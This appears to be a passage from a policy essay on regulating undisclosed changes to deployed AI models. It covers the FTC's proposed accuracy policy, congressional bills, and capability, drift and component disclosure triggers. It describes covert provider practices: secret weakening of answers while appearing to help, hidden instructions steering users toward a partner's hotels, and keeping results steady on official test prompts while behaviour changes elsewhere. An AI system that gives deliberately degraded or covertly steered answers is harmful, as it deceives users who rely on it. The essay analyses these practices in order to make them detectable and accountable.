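US law on deceptive practices isn't limited to particular AI components, so it can cover almost any kind of change. The FTC (2016) calls a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. A reseller that charges for Claude Opus 5 and secretly supplies a cheaper model would fairly clearly fit this description. A company that supplies the right model but quietly makes some answers worse is a harder case, because it may never have promised a particular quality.

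On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer answers towards a hidden aim. Its theory is that this may deceive users, because AI companies have led people to expect the best answer a system can give within its technical limits, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Unintentional model errors generally don't count as deception. A company can avoid the problem through disclosure, but the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what people expect, and a sentence in the terms of service isn't enough. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that the disclosure must make clear that the company is putting other objectives first.

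By that standard, the passage in the system card would probably not have been enough to disclose Fable 5's hidden safeguard. The FTC (2026) traces its proposal to an executive order of December 2025, so it was not a response to that case. The agency is mainly concerned with changes that reflect political ideology, including those that companies make to comply with state laws such as Colorado's.

A footnote in the proposal also exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the US Constitution doesn't protect, according to Sayyed (2026) in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, a submission published by the think tank TechFreedom. This exemption might have helped Anthropic, whose limits on AI development had a safety purpose, but those limits don't fit neatly into either category.

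Sayyed calls the exemption unprincipled because a secret safety restriction frustrates a user's request in the same way as a secret political aim. On this view, the FTC should require disclosure of both or neither, unless it has evidence that people expect one and not the other. This is a good criticism of the proposal, but it doesn't show that safety restrictions should be secret. People may well expect a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but they are much less likely to expect it to give a deliberately weaker answer while appearing to help.

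Sayyed also objects that the FTC has too little evidence of what people expect. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are ordinary advertising exaggeration, not promises about how a model works. The proposal cites a figure that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. That may show that people rely on the answers, but they could still expect a company to balance accuracy against safety, tone and other aims. Surveys could settle this fairly cheaply by describing specific hidden changes and asking people whether those changes would have affected their decision to use the product.

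The FTC is traditionally less concerned about deception when a product is cheap, frequently bought, and easy to evaluate, because dissatisfied customers will go elsewhere. Sayyed argues that many AI services fit this description, but acknowledges that some answers are harder to evaluate than others. The face-search and e-book experiments give strong reason to doubt this argument, since participants could not reliably tell when a model had changed or was steering them. Frequent use does not help customers respond to a decline in quality that they can't see.

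Even if the FTC adopts the proposal, it will have limited force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case. According to DLA Piper (2026), the three AI cases the agency had filed since April 2025 concerned deceptive marketing claims. A case about a hidden change would need different evidence, such as internal records of the company's instructions to its model.

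### Bills in Congress

Several bills would require more disclosure, though mostly about models and companies, not individual answers. In September 2026, four senators from both parties announced a bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The same four had signed a letter, published by the Office of Sen. Katie Britt, asking companies to keep monitoring their models and to disclose new developments that affect security and users' safety. A duty like that would cover some changes after release, but a company could reasonably say that a cheaper router or a shorter thinking time is not a safety matter.

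A House bill introduced by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Auditors with access to a company's systems could find changes that no outside test would reveal. A Senate draft might reduce disclosure in some states. It would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Its effect on rules like SB 53 would depend on the final wording.

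The AI Labeling Act, which three senators introduced on 25 June, comes closest to identifying the source of a particular output. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026), it would require AI-generated audio, video and images to carry a visible label and a hidden record of the system used and the time. If the record named the exact model version, a similar rule for text would let users see when the model behind their answers had changed. It would not show them when a provider had given the same version a new hidden instruction.

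### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three measurable triggers, each with its own duty. Suppose an invented company, Tern, makes three changes to its chatbot in one year.

After Tern retrains the model in March, the model's score on a fixed set of hacking problems rises from 20% to 45%. If the regulator's threshold is ten percentage points, this rise is a capability trigger, and Tern has to repeat its full safety evaluation. Tern would also have to repeat it if the model began refusing dangerous requests much more or less often, or gained a new dangerous ability.

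In June, Tern compresses the model's weights to save money. The benchmark scores barely change, but on 5,000 fixed prompts, the share of answers in the requested format falls from 98% to 93%. If that drop exceeds the limit for such shifts, it is a drift trigger, and Tern has to update its documentation. A customer whose software depends on that format would then know why the software had started to fail.

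In September, Tern adds a hidden instruction to recommend a partner's hotels. The benchmarks and most of the 5,000 prompts aren't about hotels, so the change doesn't set off the first two triggers. But any edit to the hidden instructions is a component trigger, so Tern must log the change within a fixed period. Changes to classifiers, routing, tools and the amount of computing effort are also component triggers.

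Setting the drift threshold is harder than it looks. *RADE* (2026), a paper on running language models safely, suggests a simple measure of the difference between two versions:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here x is a request, and g₁ and g₂ are the kinds of outcome the old and new versions choose for it, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. If 200 of Tern's 5,000 prompts get a different kind of outcome, D is 4%. The paper uses the measure to find requests that need inspection and warns that it misses changes within an answer, so D is zero for a model that still answers but does so less expertly.

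Random variation can also make D greater than zero when nothing has changed. In the compression study, two runs of the same small model gave different safety labels on 15% to 19% of prompts, so a limit of 4% would flag such models constantly. A regulator would have to measure this variation and set the limit above it, or require tests with the randomness switched off.

Companies may also learn to keep their results steady on the official prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving trusted outsiders private ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. They offer their thresholds as examples and do not settle which changes in behaviour should matter most.

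Of the three triggers, the component trigger is the most useful against a narrow covert change. A safeguard that affects 0.03% of ordinary traffic would affect only one or two of 5,000 typical prompts, too few for a drift test to detect. But it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. They can measure capability and drift by sending prompts, if the provider's terms allow it, whereas only the provider knows that it has edited a hidden instruction. The duty would therefore need inspections or penalties to enforce it.

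Some future systems may change continuously rather than in separate steps. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes models that keep learning while they serve users. A company could not sensibly log every adjustment to such a model, but it could test the model for drift each week and report when the total drift exceeded a limit.

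### How much to disclose, and to whom

Anthropic at first hid the limits on Fable 5 because a notice can help people get around a safeguard, though it later switched to a visible fallback. That is a reason not to label individual answers, but a much weaker reason not to make a general announcement, and Anthropic itself made one. It doesn't justify hiding that a provider has compressed its weights, shortened the thinking time or taken money from a hotel chain, since these changes have no security purpose.

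Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A router may be the product of years of work on cutting costs, and a rival could copy a good set of hidden instructions in seconds. However, a company can report that it has changed its instructions, and how this affected its test results, without publishing the text. It can also publish a hash, which identifies a version without revealing its contents. Together AI already publishes the precision of its models, and after the "white genocide" incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's hidden instructions.

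Too many notices could be as useless as none, because a provider may adjust its system many times a month and few people would read an email about each adjustment. Even a notice about a large change has little effect if nobody reads it. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that in January, Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with about twice as many weights. The company had announced this publicly, but a customer's program would have kept running without any warning.

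Chauvin argues that companies should disclose even small changes so that customers can check whether their uses still work. This makes sense for developers, who can have software read the log and rerun their tests after each entry, but only two of the nine providers on the scorecard publish release notes in a form that software can easily read. For ordinary chatbot users, a short notice about large changes and a label on specially treated answers would be more practical.

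If such labels appeared on 0.03% of traffic, a user would see one about every 3,300 answers on average. Even so, many more people could learn of a change. In the earlier illustration, only ten of 1,000 affected users correctly reported an altered answer. About half of the people in the advertising experiment noticed the "Sponsored" link. If the same share of the 1,000 users noticed a label, about 500 would know of the change without having to check the answer.

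A label has to give people information they can act on. Labels on AI advertising and persuasion often failed to change what people chose or believed, but a programmer who learns that a weaker model wrote some code can test it more carefully or use another service. Labels on individual answers suit routing and safety filters, because the provider knows which answers it has treated differently. Compressing or retraining the whole model affects every answer, so a new version number with a date would be clearer.

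Where a label would help attackers, the provider could give the details to independent auditors instead. The auditors could examine a sample of the requests caught by a hidden safeguard and count how many were innocent. This would test Anthropic's claim that secrecy allows a narrower filter. But audits would protect individual users less well than users as a group, because an auditor bound to confidentiality couldn't warn an engineer who had received a weakened answer.

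Once the provider had replaced a filter, it could send the engineer and other affected customers a delayed notice saying which answers to recheck. To prevent the provider from rewriting its records in the meantime, a regulator could require it to publish a hash of the hidden rules on the day they took effect and the rules themselves later. Anyone could then check that the two matched. The provider would need to add random text to the rules before calculating the hash, because otherwise outsiders could guess short rules and test their guesses against it.

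If a provider delays telling users that it weakened an answer, they may act on the answer before they find out. The delay could also conflict with Article 19 of the EU directive, which requires advance notice of changes that do more than minor harm. A notice that arrives months later can't correct the expectations people had when they relied on the answer. A provider that wanted to delay the details would therefore still need to tell users clearly, before they relied on the service, that it might weaken some kinds of answer without marking them.
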